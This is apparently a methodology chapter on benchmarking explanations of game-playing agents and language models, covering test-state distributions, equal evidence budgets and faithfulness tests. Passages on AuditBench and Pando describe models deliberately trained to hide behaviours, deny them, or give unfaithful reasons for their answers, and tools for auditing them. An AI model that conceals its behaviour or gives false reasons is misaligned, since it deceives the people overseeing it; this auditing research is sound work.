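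The incomplete program was wrong on less than 1% of the states that the planner visited, so a tester who switched from random games to competent ones and averaged over all states would still have reported an accuracy above 99%. The errors occur at the very end of a game, where there are few states but the result depends on them. An explanation that leaves out a rare but decisive behavior of its target could get a high fidelity score in the same way, so it makes sense to report late or decisive states separately, whichever source the tester picks.

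Many games may not have this problem. Aguilar Martín found no comparable difference in length between random and competent games of Connect Four, 6 × 6 tic-tac-toe or Trike, a game about trapping a shared pawn. None of the extra rules tried in Connect Four both came up rarely in random play and mattered in competent play. A tester can look for the warning sign by playing only a few hundred games from each source and comparing how many reach the move limit. Median length was unreliable in the 5 × 5 game because competent games either ended quickly or ran to the limit.

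### The target's own play

States from the target's own play show how it normally behaves, and each situation counts in proportion to how often it comes up. RevengeBench and many tests of decision trees use such states. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) fitted trees to networks that steer five simulated drones toward three targets. They trained the trees on 100,000 decisions recorded over 1,000 episodes, and the trees agreed with the networks on 97.9% of another 20,000 decisions.

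The disagreements in the remaining 2.1% were spread unevenly, with 68% occurring where a drone had at least three neighbours within communication range and only 7% where another drone was dangerously close. A model built from the trees predicted a 43.8% chance of reaching all three targets, while the networks reached them in 48.2% of episodes. The model's estimated collision rate was within 0.1 percentage points of the true one. So with the same overall fidelity, the model predicted collisions well and success much less well. Farooq and Iqbal also point out that their results hold only for starting positions drawn evenly from the whole area, and might differ if the drones started in a cluster. Describing a test set as the target's own play is therefore incomplete without saying how the games begin.

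Test states taken from the target's own play leave out the states the target avoids. According to Avery, Kenney and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interventional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, networks that differ only in training details such as their starting weights can act identically in familiar states and radically differently in unfamiliar ones. The claim comes from earlier work by Witty and colleagues. If two trained networks can differ in this way, two surrogates certainly can. A test on the target's own play would then give both surrogates the same score, even if one were wrong almost everywhere else.

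Test states from target play tend to favour behaviour-cloned surrogates, as does the held-out data in the previous section. Target play can still be a useful test, because the goal is often to describe ordinary behaviour well. But a high score on it doesn't show that the explanation would hold if someone changed the position.

If the target and its opponent both always make the same move in the same state, every game is identical. The tic-tac-toe program's game in the first section would supply the same four states however often the tester repeated it. The tester therefore has to vary something, such as the opening, the opponent or an occasional action. *VS-Bench* starts each episode of the video game Pong with 1 to 30 steps of standing still and uses "sticky" actions, which means that the previous action repeats with a probability of 25%.

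Another way to obtain plausible states is to take them from an agent that is not being compared. Avery and colleagues trained eleven agents with each learning algorithm on Atari games, took 30 states from the play of one agent, and compared how the other ten acted in those states. Someone comparing explanations could adapt this method by training a second copy of the target with a different seed and letting it play. Its states would probably resemble the target's, but they would not be the recordings from which a surrogate learned. This requires access to the training procedure, which an outside tester may not have.

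They also altered each state, for example by removing a shelter or an enemy in Space Invaders, while keeping the game similar enough that a person could still play it. The altered states are unfamiliar in one respect and normal in all others. They are a harder test than ordinary play and a more relevant one than random positions. However, someone has to choose the changes, and should also do so before any scoring.

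### Human and expert play

Games between strong players contain long plans, standard openings and carefully played endings, most of which random play will never produce. These games suit a coach or a commentator who wants to know how the target handles positions that people care about. But they leave out the positions that follow the target's own typical mistakes. If the target is much weaker than the experts, its moves would differ from theirs early in the game, and it would never reach the later positions on the list.

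Expert states may favour explanations that lean on general knowledge of good play. Suppose a language model reads a written explanation and then predicts the target's move. In a well-known chess position, it could name the strongest move without using the explanation, and if the target is strong, that prediction would often be right. Running the same model without the explanation would show how much of the score comes from its own knowledge of chess.

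The source of the games also limits what a test can measure. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) compares sparse autoencoders on two networks of identical design, one trained on 16 million human chess games from Lichess and the other on 20 million randomly generated Othello games. For both networks, it tests how well the autoencoders' features identify which piece is on which square. This gives 8 × 8 × 12 = 768 properties in chess and 8 × 8 × 2 = 128 in Othello.

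The chess tests also covered properties that matter for strategy, such as whether a piece is pinned, meaning that moving it would expose a more valuable piece behind it to attack. The Othello tests left strategy out because that network had learned to play random legal moves. An autoencoder that is especially good at finding strategic concepts could therefore show that strength only on the chess network. The choice of test states can impose the same limit, because if pins almost never occur in them, nobody can reliably measure whether a method detects pins.

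### A target that learned from random games

Random positions are normal input for the Othello network, usually called OthelloGPT. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) report in *From States to Dynamics* that it was trained on 20 million games of uniformly random legal play, so the objection that a target's behaviour in random states is an accident doesn't apply. Expert games would be the unusual test, since good players avoid most of the positions the network saw in training.

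Another version of the network was trained on real championship games. Cao and colleagues report that Vafa and colleagues found it produced mostly invalid games once even a small fraction of its moves had been swapped for other legal ones. It also treated the same board differently depending on the moves that had led there. A tester using random-action states would learn a good deal about how this version breaks down and much less about how it plays. Both versions play the same game, so a tester needs to know how the target was trained, as well as the rules, to choose a distribution of test states.

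Karvonen and colleagues tested their autoencoders on 1,000 separate games, and the Othello games were presumably random, like those in training. If so, this interpretability benchmark is scored on random-action states because the network was trained only on random play. That reason does not support using random actions as a neutral test of targets that learned in some other way.

Move agreement would be a poor score for OthelloGPT in any case. A perfect copy of its training data would give every legal move the same probability, so which move comes out slightly ahead is close to chance. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained similar networks on several variants of the game and compared whole sets of probabilities instead:

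$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,U)}$$

Here $P$ holds the ideal probabilities, $Q$ holds the network's, and $U$ gives every move the same probability, legal or not. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. A perfect network scores 1 and guessing uniformly scores 0, however many legal moves a position has. The network for standard Othello scored 0.995. To score an explanation this way, a tester would replace $P$ with the target's probabilities and $Q$ with the explanation's.

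### An even grid

An even grid gives equal weight to every combination, including rare ones that neither the target nor a random player would reach in a reasonable number of games. It favours methods that gather their data by querying the target evenly over the same grid. Surrogates that concentrate on frequently visited states do worse on it.

Much of the grid can be irrelevant or impossible. Each of the nine squares in tic-tac-toe can hold X, O or nothing, which makes 3⁹ = 19,683 boards. Aguilar Martín counted 5,478 reachable ones, so no legal game produces the other 72% or so. The CartPole grid in the previous section had a similar weakness, though its doubtful states were physically possible. If the reachable states are few enough to list, the tester should use only those.

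A grid works better for a small component with few possible inputs. Farooq and Iqbal needed a simple stand-in for the part of their network that sets how much weight a drone gives to a neighbour's message. They ran that part on all 2,560 combinations of 20 distance steps and 128 message codes, and grouped the outputs into four coarse bins to make a table. On states from actual flights, the table agreed with the network 96.2% of the time. Building an explanation on a grid and testing it on real play makes sense because the table covers every input and the score reflects the inputs that occur in play.

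### Mixtures

A mixture of sources can cover both ordinary and unusual states, and even a tiny share from a second source can expose an error that the main source misses. Aguilar Martín built a small game with hidden information, called Beacon, and a program that had to work out which hidden states were possible. The program contained an error in a part of the game that random play almost never reaches. It passed all 8,156 checks from random games, yet the agent that relied on it lost every game. After Aguilar Martín replaced one of 2,000 random games with a game played by a competent planner, the program failed 4 of 8,190 checks.

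That was enough to reject the program, because the test allowed no mistakes. In a comparison of fidelity scores, the same four failures would lower the score from 100% to 99.95%, which nobody would notice. A few added games can therefore help find an error, but they can't affect a ranking based on an average. When the added games make up a larger share of the test, the average tends to favour whichever method does better on the larger part, so the tester should publish a separate score for each part, as with the two groups of states in the previous section.

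Instead of pooling states from random games and the target's own games, a tester can mix the two sources within a game by starting with a few random moves and then letting the target play on. In tic-tac-toe, one random move by each side can produce any of the 72 boards with one X and one O. The states that follow show how the target plays from positions it would not have reached on its own. Such sequences seldom occur in fully random games and never occur in the target's ordinary games, so random openings are useful when the target's own play is too repetitive.

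### What "random" means

Two testers can draw "uniformly random legal moves" and get different distributions of states, because they may count moves differently. *CoToan* (Nguyen, 2026) analyzes this problem for Vietnamese Mathematical Chess, where pieces carry numbers and a capture is legal if an arithmetic operation on two friendly pieces gives the distance to the enemy piece. Sometimes two operations justify the same capture. With an 8 and a 3, division rounded down and the remainder both give 2, so the capture could be counted as one move or two.

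Let $A(S)$ be the set of legal moves in state $S$, and let $k(a)$ be the number of descriptions that move $a$ has. Sampling evenly over moves and sampling evenly over descriptions give

$$p_{\text{move}}(a) = \frac{1}{|A(S)|} \qquad\qquad p_{\text{description}}(a) = \frac{k(a)}{\sum_{b \in A(S)} k(b)}$$

Suppose a state has three legal moves, and one of them is a capture with two descriptions:

| Move | Descriptions | Even over moves | Even over descriptions |
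|---|---|---|---|
| Step left | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Step right | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Capture | 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Both samplers play by the same rules and can reach the same boards. But a line of three such captures is more than three times as likely under the second sampler, with a probability of 1/8 compared with 1/27 under the first. In Nguyen's example, the state has 43 moves and 44 descriptions, so the chance of the double capture rises from 1/43 to 2/44, or 1/22. Only 6 of the 66 positions Nguyen examined contained such a case, and the 66 were not a sample of normal play.

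The same thing can happen in games without any arithmetic. In the Coin Dilemma game of *VS-Bench*, a player in the top left corner of the grid stays put after choosing "up", "left" or "stay", and the benchmark counts all three as the same answer when scoring predictions. If the commands are the four directions and "stay", a player who picks evenly among the five commands stays in the corner 3/5 of the time, while one who picks evenly among the three different results stays there 1/3 of the time. Random players who pick among commands will therefore spend longer in corners, and more of the test states will have a player in a corner.

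"Random games" can also mean games drawn uniformly from all complete games. Suppose the first player has two moves, one of which allows a single continuation and the other three. Choosing a random move on every turn gives each first move a probability of 1/2, while choosing uniformly among the four complete games gives them probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4. Karvonen and colleagues describe the Othello data as a uniform sample from the game tree, which could mean either method. Cao and colleagues describe uniformly random legal play, which suggests a random choice on every turn. A short piece of sampling code would show which method was used more clearly than a description.

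### Settings to fix

A seed reproduces a list of states only if the other settings are the same. The tester should decide at least these before generating anything:

- **Legal-move rule.** Which moves the random player may choose, whether passing counts as a move, and whether different commands with the same result count once or several times.
- **Random opening.** How many random moves come first, whether that number is fixed or drawn from a range, and whether the states from the opening itself go on the list.
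- **Cut-off.** When an unfinished game stops and who wins it, if anyone.
- **Share of random actions.** How often a random action replaces the chosen one after the opening, and for which player.

The starting positions and the opponent need the same treatment whenever they can vary.

The cut-off on game length is easy to overlook. Chawla and colleagues capped all their games at 60 moves, the natural maximum in ordinary Othello. But one of their variants removes captured pieces instead of flipping them, so its games can last much longer, and the data contains no states beyond the sixtieth move. That may not matter for their question about board representations, but it would matter to anyone testing how a target behaves late in that game.

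A cut-off can also make the board alone an incomplete record of the state. In Vietnamese Mathematical Chess as Nguyen defines it, the player with the higher score wins after 300 plies. The best move on the same board can therefore depend on whether 200 plies remain or only one. If the target receives the number of plies left as input, the list has to store it too. Otherwise the tester may give the target a different state from the one in the game and blame the explanation for the mismatch.

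Even a small share of random actions matters, because its effect grows with the length of the game, as the previous section showed. The tester can record where each random action occurred and report the states before and after it separately. Whether to keep near-copies of a state on the list is a scoring decision.

### Choosing one primary distribution

The tester should name one primary distribution before scoring any method, and choose it based on where people will use the explanation. If they want to know how the target normally plays, the primary distribution should come from the target's own games, with stated openings and opponents. If they will put the target in arbitrary positions, or if it learned from random games as OthelloGPT did, states reached by random actions are the better choice. Human games suit a comparison between the target and human players. If the game is small enough,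 the tester can use every reachable state, but must then decide how to weight each one.

When the explanation has no clear main use, states from the target's own play are the safer default, because an explanation that fails on them doesn't describe what the target usually does. States reached by random actions make a good second distribution, since they are easy to generate and show whether the explanation still holds outside the target's usual play. If random actions are the primary source, the target's own play should be the second.

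The tester should publish both scores for every method and rank the methods by the primary one. If the order changes on the second list, the tester should report the change and not average the two scores. A tester who thinks of a better distribution after seeing the scores can still report scores on it, but as an exploratory result that doesn't replace the primary one.

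## Giving every method the same evidence and budget

A method can win on a shared test set because it saw more of the target's behaviour beforehand, or because it saw part of the test. Suppose the test states are the 72 tic-tac-toe boards with one X and one O. A lookup table holds the target's move on 54 of them and guesses among the seven free squares on the rest. A rule learner has seen 18 of those 54 boards, remembers them, and has found a rule that gives the target's move on 70% of the boards it hasn't seen. Their scores are:

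$$F(\text{table}) = \tfrac{54}{72} + \tfrac{18}{72} \times \tfrac{1}{7} = 0.786$$
$$F(\text{rule}) = \tfrac{18}{72} + \tfrac{54}{72} \times 0.70 = 0.775$$

The lookup table scores higher overall than the rule learner, although it explains nothing. On the 18 boards new to both, the table is right about 14% of the time and the rule learner about 70%. If the table had held only 18 boards too, it would have scored 35.7%.

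### What to equalise or declare

Every method should form its explanation from the same number of states, drawn from the same source, and none of those states should be on the test list. Neighbouring positions in a game are nearly identical, so it is safer to split the data by game than by state. If a method has used test states, its score will drop on states that no method has used, as the table's did. If it has only used more states than the other methods, its lead will shrink when the tester reruns it with fewer.

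A *query* is a request for the target's action in a state that the method has picked. DAgger and STACHE rely on queries, while behaviour cloning uses none. Methods given the same recordings can therefore end up with very different amounts of evidence, so the tester should count queries as well as recorded states. Queries also have to stop before the test begins. A method that can still query the target can get the answers from it, so it will score close to 100% and then do much worse once the tester disconnects the target.

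Methods can't all have equal access to the network's internals, because a sparse autoencoder needs the network's activations, while a program written from recorded games needs only states and moves. Researchers call methods that use the network's internals *white-box* and those that use only its inputs and outputs *black-box*. The tester should declare which methods had access and add a *black-box baseline*, in which the same reader sees the same examples as with a white-box tool, but without the tool's output. If the baseline predicts just as well, the white-box score is not evidence that the tool found anything useful inside the network.

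Computing time matters most for methods that keep improving for as long as they run. If a score is still rising at the time limit, the ranking may depend on the limit, so the tester should report scores at two or three limits. The limit should also cover everything a method uses. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested an agent (a language model that uses tools) on finding hidden behaviours in other language models. They stopped the agent once it had written 25,000 tokens (word fragments). It succeeded in about 35% of runs when it could have the target model continue raw text, and in 58.0% when an auxiliary model wrote a varied batch of prompts for the same technique. The limit excluded tool output, so the auxiliary model's work did not count towards it.

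Tuning effort is harder to measure, but it can produce gaps as large as those between methods. In *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models trained on hidden rules, a coding agent spent about 25.5 hours and $600 improving a prediction method. Accuracy rose from 80.7% with the best existing tool to 82.7% on the type of model used for tuning, and from 79.2% to 80.6% on other scenarios. Both gains are within the margin of error, but a two-point lead between rival methods could also come from tuning. Such a lead tends to shrink on targets not used for tuning.

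The language model that turns a tool's output into predictions can also draw on its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two tools in which a second language model describes the target's activations in words, using factual questions such as which currency a country uses. The better tool answered 64% correctly with one model and 61% with another. The same models scored 64% and 68% when given the text the target had read and no activations. In a further test where the describing model and the target knew different things, the descriptions often reflected the describing model's knowledge instead of the target's. As with the chess reader in the previous section, a run without the tool shows how much the reader can predict on its own. The tester should also check whether a different reader changes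 the ranking.

### Fixed evidence or a fixed budget

A tester can give methods equal access to the target's behaviour in two ways. With *fixed evidence*, the tester picks the states, records the target's action in each, and gives every method the same record. With a *fixed budget*, each method picks its own states to query, up to the same limit.

The choice matters for the tic-tac-toe program. On the 72 boards above, O has only one mark and can't threaten anything, so a record of those boards would not reveal the target's blocking rule to any method. With a budget, a method could query the target on a board where O threatens to complete a line, and the target's reply would be strong evidence of the rule.

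A method that wins under a fixed budget may be better at interpreting evidence, or it may only be better at choosing states. Psychologists face the same problem when they compare students who choose their own exercises with students who don't, and one solution is a *yoked* design. In *An In Vivo Study of Self-Regulated Study Sequencing in Introductory Psychology Courses*, each student who couldn't choose received the sequence of problems that another student had chosen, so both groups saw the same material.

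Explanation methods can swap records in the same way. Suppose methods X and Y each make 100 queries, and the tester then runs both methods on both records:

| | Record chosen by X | Record chosen by Y |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of X | 85% | 70% |
| Fidelity of Y | 84% | 72% |

When each method uses its own record under a fixed budget, X leads Y 85% to 72%. When both use the same record, the gap shrinks to one point in X's favor on X's record and two points in Y's favor on Y's. Almost all of X's advantage comes from choosing better states.

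When methods swap records, a low score can mean that the borrowed record was a poor fit rather than that the method reasons badly. *Do it yourself*, a study of children learning about water displacement, notes that one learner's choices may not fit another learner's predictions. Similarly, X may pick states that distinguish between its own candidate explanations but are of little use for testing Y's.

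AuditBench lets the agent choose its questions. It contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it, and the agent ends by making ten guesses about the behaviour. The tools provide unequal evidence. An automated auditor called Petri runs conversations from 106 starting instructions and supplies the 50 transcripts it rates most concerning or bizarre, while the sparse autoencoder reads activations from 50 generic prompts.

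Despite this apparent advantage for Petri, the agent succeeded in 30.9% of runs with Petri's transcripts and 35.5% with no extra tool. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents that had read Petri's summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents without them. The lower score therefore reflects both how useful the transcripts were and how much less the agent questioned the target.

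### The elicitation confounder

If someone can learn how a target behaves by questioning or observing it, a white-box tool may appear to help when the real cause is better questioning. Zhong and colleagues call this the *elicitation confounder*. They also derive a limit on how much a tool can add:

$$0 \le A_{\text{tool}} - A_{\text{base}} \le \sqrt{I/2}$$

$A_{\text{base}}$ is the best accuracy any predictor could reach on new inputs with only the recorded examples and whatever explanation the target gives in words. $A_{\text{tool}}$ is the best accuracy when the predictor also has the tool's output. $I$ is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much that output reveals about the target's yes-or-no answer to a predictor that already has the new input, the recorded examples and the explanation.

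The difference can't be negative, because a predictor can ignore the tool. The best predictor always picks the likelier answer, so its accuracy can rise by no more than the average amount by which the tool's output shifts the probability of "yes". Pinsker's inequality bounds that shift by the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities with and without the tool, and the average divergence is the mutual information. The best possible accuracy therefore can't rise if the tool adds no information, and can rise by at most 5 percentage points if it adds 0.005 nats (the unit of information used with natural logarithms).

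Most game-playing networks give no explanations in words, so the black-box baseline needs only the recorded moves. Because readers don't predict perfectly, a tool might help them by pointing out a pattern already in the examples, or hurt by distracting them. Comparing against the baseline therefore shows whether a tool helped a particular reader, but a gain doesn't prove that the information was unavailable from outside the network.

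### Pando

Zhong and colleagues built Pando to separate these effects. They trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, to answer yes or no according to hidden decision trees. Each copy reads ten facts about a car, a film or a request that might break a policy, and its tree uses one to four of them. A tree might answer "yes" if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. The ten facts correspond to a game state and the answer to an action, although the task is not a game.

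The models come in three versions. The *faithful* explanation models learned to follow each answer with a reason taken from their real tree. The *unfaithful* explanation models learned to give the right answer with a reason from a different tree that shares no facts with the real one. The *no explanation* models learned only the answers. There are 20 models for each combination of version, tree depth and scenario. Zhong and colleagues kept only models that followed their tree on more than 95% of validation inputs.

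For each model tested, the researchers generated 100 inputs and picked ten at random. Every method received the same ten inputs with the tested model's answers, and each white-box tool ran on those ten inputs only. GPT-5.1 turned the examples and any tool output into a written rule, and GPT-4.1 used the rule to predict the tested model's answers to the other 90 inputs. The prompts were the same apart from the tool output. The table gives the percentage of those answers that each method predicted correctly, with 90% confidence intervals of about ±2 points, or ±1.3 for nearest neighbour.

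| Method | Access | No explanation | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | black-box | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Examples and the model's stated reason | black-box | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Vote among decision trees | black-box | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |
| Nearest neighbour | black-box | 65.1 | 64.7 | 66.0 |
| Relevance patching | white-box | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient | white-box | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
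| Sparse autoencoder | white-box | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | white-box | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Residual-token similarity | white-box | 74.6 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
| Circuit tracing | white-box | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

The gradient method measures how strongly small changes to each input word would affect the answer, and relevance patching refines it. These were the only two white-box tools that consistently beat the baseline of examples alone. Zhong and colleagues reported that all the other tools scored within about one point of that baseline, though circuit tracing scored 2.3 points below it with faithful explanations.

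The faithful condition illustrates the elicitation confounder. Relevance patching raises accuracy by 6.4 points over the examples alone, but asking the model for its reason raises it by 8.8 points and needs no access to the weights. With unfaithful explanations, asking lowers accuracy by 1.9 points, while relevance patching still raises it by 3.7.

The choice of black-box baseline also affects how impressive a method's lead looks. The vote among decision trees collects trees that fit the ten examples and lets them vote on each new input. It uses neither the weights nor a language model, yet it comes within 0.2 points of relevance patching in the unfaithful condition. Without this baseline, relevance patching's lead there would look much more impressive. The vote does have an advantage, because it assumes from the start that the hidden rule is a tree. This kind of prior knowledge should also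 be declared.

Accuracy also doesn't reflect everything the gradient tools identified. Zhong and colleagues compared the facts named in each written rule with those in the real tree, using the F1 score, which penalises both missing and superfluous facts. In the no-explanation condition, relevance patching scored 78.4% against 61.6% for the examples alone. This 16.8-point lead is much larger than its 4.7-point lead in accuracy, partly because ten examples are often too few to determine the thresholds in a rule.

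The amount of evidence also changes the size of the lead. With only three examples, relevance patching led the examples-only baseline by about 10 points in the no-explanation and unfaithful conditions. The gap narrowed as the number of examples rose toward 50, but the methods' ranking stayed the same. Giving one method three examples and another 50 could easily have changed which one scored highest.

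Zhong and colleagues fixed the inputs so that differences between the language-model methods could only come from the added information. They criticise AuditBench for not limiting black-box queries, because an agent may then get the hidden information just by asking. With fixed inputs, they also didn't need to give each tool an equally good strategy for choosing questions.

### CHIVE

Pando's rules are artificial, and a tool might do better or worse on behaviour that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, working with Anthropic, tested this with CHIVE, a system that finds odd behaviours in language models and investigates them by editing prompts. They sampled 30 responses to each of 4,714 prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations. Another language model flagged unexpected behaviours that occurred in at least 30% of the responses. An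 agent then edited the prompt in roughly 10 to 15 ways and sampled 30 new responses for each edit.

In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters had the misleading names "max" and "min". After the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30 responses.

These experiments produced claims that a particular edit changes how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counted as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The false claims are plausible because the agent had thought those edits worth trying. Karvonen and colleagues removed claims with vague causes, results that didn't repeat and edits that changed several things at once. They also balanced true and false claims before the last of these checks, and 1,294 of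 the original 4,433 claims about Gemma remained.

A predictor then read the transcript and a claim, and gave the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors also had up to five calls to a tool that reads the target's activations. The three tools were an *activation oracle*, which answers questions about activations, a *natural-language autoencoder*, which describes them in prose, and a sparse autoencoder with written labels for its features. The scores below are AUROC values, the chance that a random true claim gets a higher probability than a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

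| Predictor | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

No tool beat reading the transcript. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result with a second target and with budgets of two and ten calls. They also ran a language model overnight to improve each tool's prompts and settings, without success. The three tools rank differently with each predictor in the table, which is a good reason to test more than one predictor. The differences are tiny for two of the predictors, but Gemini did much worse with the natural-language autoencoder than without it.

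The tools did change predictions. The natural-language autoencoder made Opus predict more often that an edit would have no effect, so accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims and fell from 73% to 63% on true ones. Its descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, which Opus could usually see in the transcript anyway, but they described one as causing the other for only 3 of 479 true claims.

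Without the transcript-only predictor, an AUROC of 0.81 would have looked like strong support for all three tools. In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues say that most case studies in system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, lack such a baseline. Readers generally can't tell how much of the evidence in those cases came from the tools.

Another experiment in the study shows how equal evidence can rule out self-knowledge as an explanation for a model's success at predicting its own behaviour. The researchers trained a model to predict how edits would change its own behaviour, then trained a different model on the same 23,944 examples about the first one. If the first model had private knowledge of itself, it should have predicted more accurately. The second model did equally well, whether the target was Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B. If the second model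 had not been trained on the examples, their benefit to the first model could have been mistaken for self-knowledge.

In both CHIVE and Pando, sparse autoencoders added nothing to what a reader could get from outside the network. Gradient methods did help in Pando, and CHIVE didn't test them, so the two papers don't show that white-box tools in general are useless. It is unclear whether gradient methods would also help with board games. Each fact in Pando occupies a few words of the prompt, so a gradient tool can score it directly, whereas a pin in chess depends on the arrangement of several pieces.

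### Methods that are built to experiment

Limiting every method to a fixed set of evidence handicaps those that learn by intervening. STACHE, for example, can't work this way. CHIVE excluded activation patching, which replaces some of a network's activations to see what changes, because it comes too close to running the experiment whose result the predictor must predict. That restriction makes sense during a test, but it doesn't show how useful such a method would be for forming an explanation.

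Pando's hardest rules are trees that use four facts and have 16 endpoints. Ten random examples can reach at most ten of those endpoints. If every endpoint is equally likely, the expected number reached is $16\,(1-(15/16)^{10})$, or about 7.6, so the record contains no example for roughly half the rule. In the no-explanation condition, every method in the table was 56% to 61% accurate on these trees. A method that could choose its inputs might start from one input and change each of the ten facts in turn. These eleven queries would reveal many of the facts that matter near that starting point. Zhong and colleagues name adaptive querying as a natural next step.

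A tool can also help mainly by suggesting what to ask. In one group of AuditBench models, the agent without extra tools discovered a hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8 of 16, because features related to AI governance led it to question the model about AI policy. If the evidence had been fixed, the agent couldn't have asked those questions, and the comparison would have missed this benefit of the tool.

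This is a fair objection to using fixed evidence alone, and the best answer is to run each method once with evidence from states the tester draws and once with evidence from states the method chooses, and to report the results separately. RevengeBench, for instance, allows a comparison of passive observation with active experiments. Both conditions should use the same number of states, for example 100 each. The difference between a method's two scores then estimates how much it gains or loses by choosing its own states. If a method can choose more states than the tester supplies, the difference also includes the benefit of having more data.

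Readers in the black-box baseline must also be allowed to choose their own queries. Otherwise, readers whose tool comes with 100 queries are compared with readers who have none, which brings back the elicitation confounder. The tester also has to define what counts as one query. One action in one state is a clear unit, so a game in which the target makes 40 moves uses 40 queries. The software should refuse queries about states on the test list. A refusal reveals that a state is on the list, but not what the target does there.

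Some methods don't work in both conditions. A method that only uses recordings can't choose states, so the tester can give it random ones from the same source and report having done so. If a method needs experiments, the tester should leave its entry in the fixed-evidence column blank, since a zero would suggest that the method was tested and failed.

The choice of main ranking depends on what access users will have to the target system. Someone who studies a commercial game program through its published games can't query it, so they need the fixed-evidence ranking. A developer with a working copy of the target can run as many experiments as time allows and should look at the fixed-budget ranking first.

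## Tests whose inputs depend on the explanation

Two methods that start from the same states and evidence can still be tested on different inputs if the tester uses each explanation to alter the states before running the target on them. To test a saliency map, for example, a tester may black out the part of the screen that the map ranks highest and measure how far the target's score for its chosen action falls. Two maps that rank different parts of the screen highest are therefore tested on different inputs.

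### The general form

Suppose a target uses the brightness of the left, middle and right parts of the screen to decide whether to jump, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Its score for jumping is 10 × left + 4 × middle − 6 × right. In one state, the brightness is 0.5 on the left, 1 in the middle and 0 on the right, so the score is 9. One method makes a map by painting each part black in turn and recording how far the score falls. Another paints each part mid-gray (0.5) instead.

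| Part | Brightness | Weight | Black map | Gray map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Middle | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Right | 0 | −6 | 0 | 3 |

The two maps rank the parts in opposite orders, although both correctly record what happened. The left part is already mid-gray, so painting it gray changes nothing. Painting the right part black also changes nothing, because it is already black.

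*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* offers a general formula for tests that alter the input, the *faithfulness functional*. For a state $s$ and an explanation $e$, it is

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e; s) = \mathcal{A}_{s' \sim \nu_{s,e}}\big[\,\ell_{s,e}(s')\,\big]$$

The distribution of comparisons, $\nu_{s,e}$, determines which altered states $s'$ the tester compares with the original. The assessment $\ell_{s,e}$ rates the target's response to one altered state, and the aggregation $\mathcal{A}$ combines the ratings, usually by taking their mean. The rule for choosing altered states may use the explanation but not the target's scores, which stops a tester from keeping only the alterations on which a favoured explanation does well.

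In a published test called *comprehensiveness*, the tester removes whatever the explanation marks as important. Suppose each map marks one part of the screen, and the tester removes that part by painting it black. The black map marks the left part, and the score falls from 9 to 4. The gray map marks the right part, which was already black, so the score stays at 9. A map's rating is the mean fall in score, which with a single comparison is 5 for the black map and 0 for the gray one. These ratings come from two different screens, one with the left part painted black and one unchanged.

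*Explanation infidelity* uses alterations drawn independently of the explanation. In a simplified version, the tester blackens each of the three parts in turn and treats the map's value for that part as a prediction of the fall. The assessment is the negative squared error, so higher is better. The black map predicts all three falls exactly. The gray map is off by 5, 2 and 3, a mean squared error of 12.7. The gray map still gets the lower assessment, but both maps are assessed on the same three screens.

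The small $e$ under $\nu$ therefore shows whether a test gives every method the same inputs. In six of the eight published criteria that the paper rewrites in this form, the explanation determines what the tester alters. The exceptions are infidelity and a related measure, faithfulness correlation. The paper also proves that any two of infidelity, comprehensiveness and *sufficiency* (which keeps only what the explanation names) can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

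### Deletion and insertion tests

The *deletion test* applies the same idea to a whole picture, a few pixels at a time:

1. Make the map for a state and sort the pixels by importance.
2. Replace the most important few with a *fill*, such as black, gray, noise or a blurred copy of the picture.
3. Run the target on the altered picture and record its score for the action it originally chose.
4. Replace the next few pixels and run the target again, until the fill covers everything.
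5. Plot the score against the share of pixels replaced and measure the area under the curve.

A small area is good for the map because it means the score fell quickly. The *insertion test* starts from a picture made entirely of fill and uncovers the most important pixels first, so a large area is good. Both tests are still in use. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025), for example, applies them to image classifiers and replaces 1.8% of the pixels at each step with a heavily blurred version.

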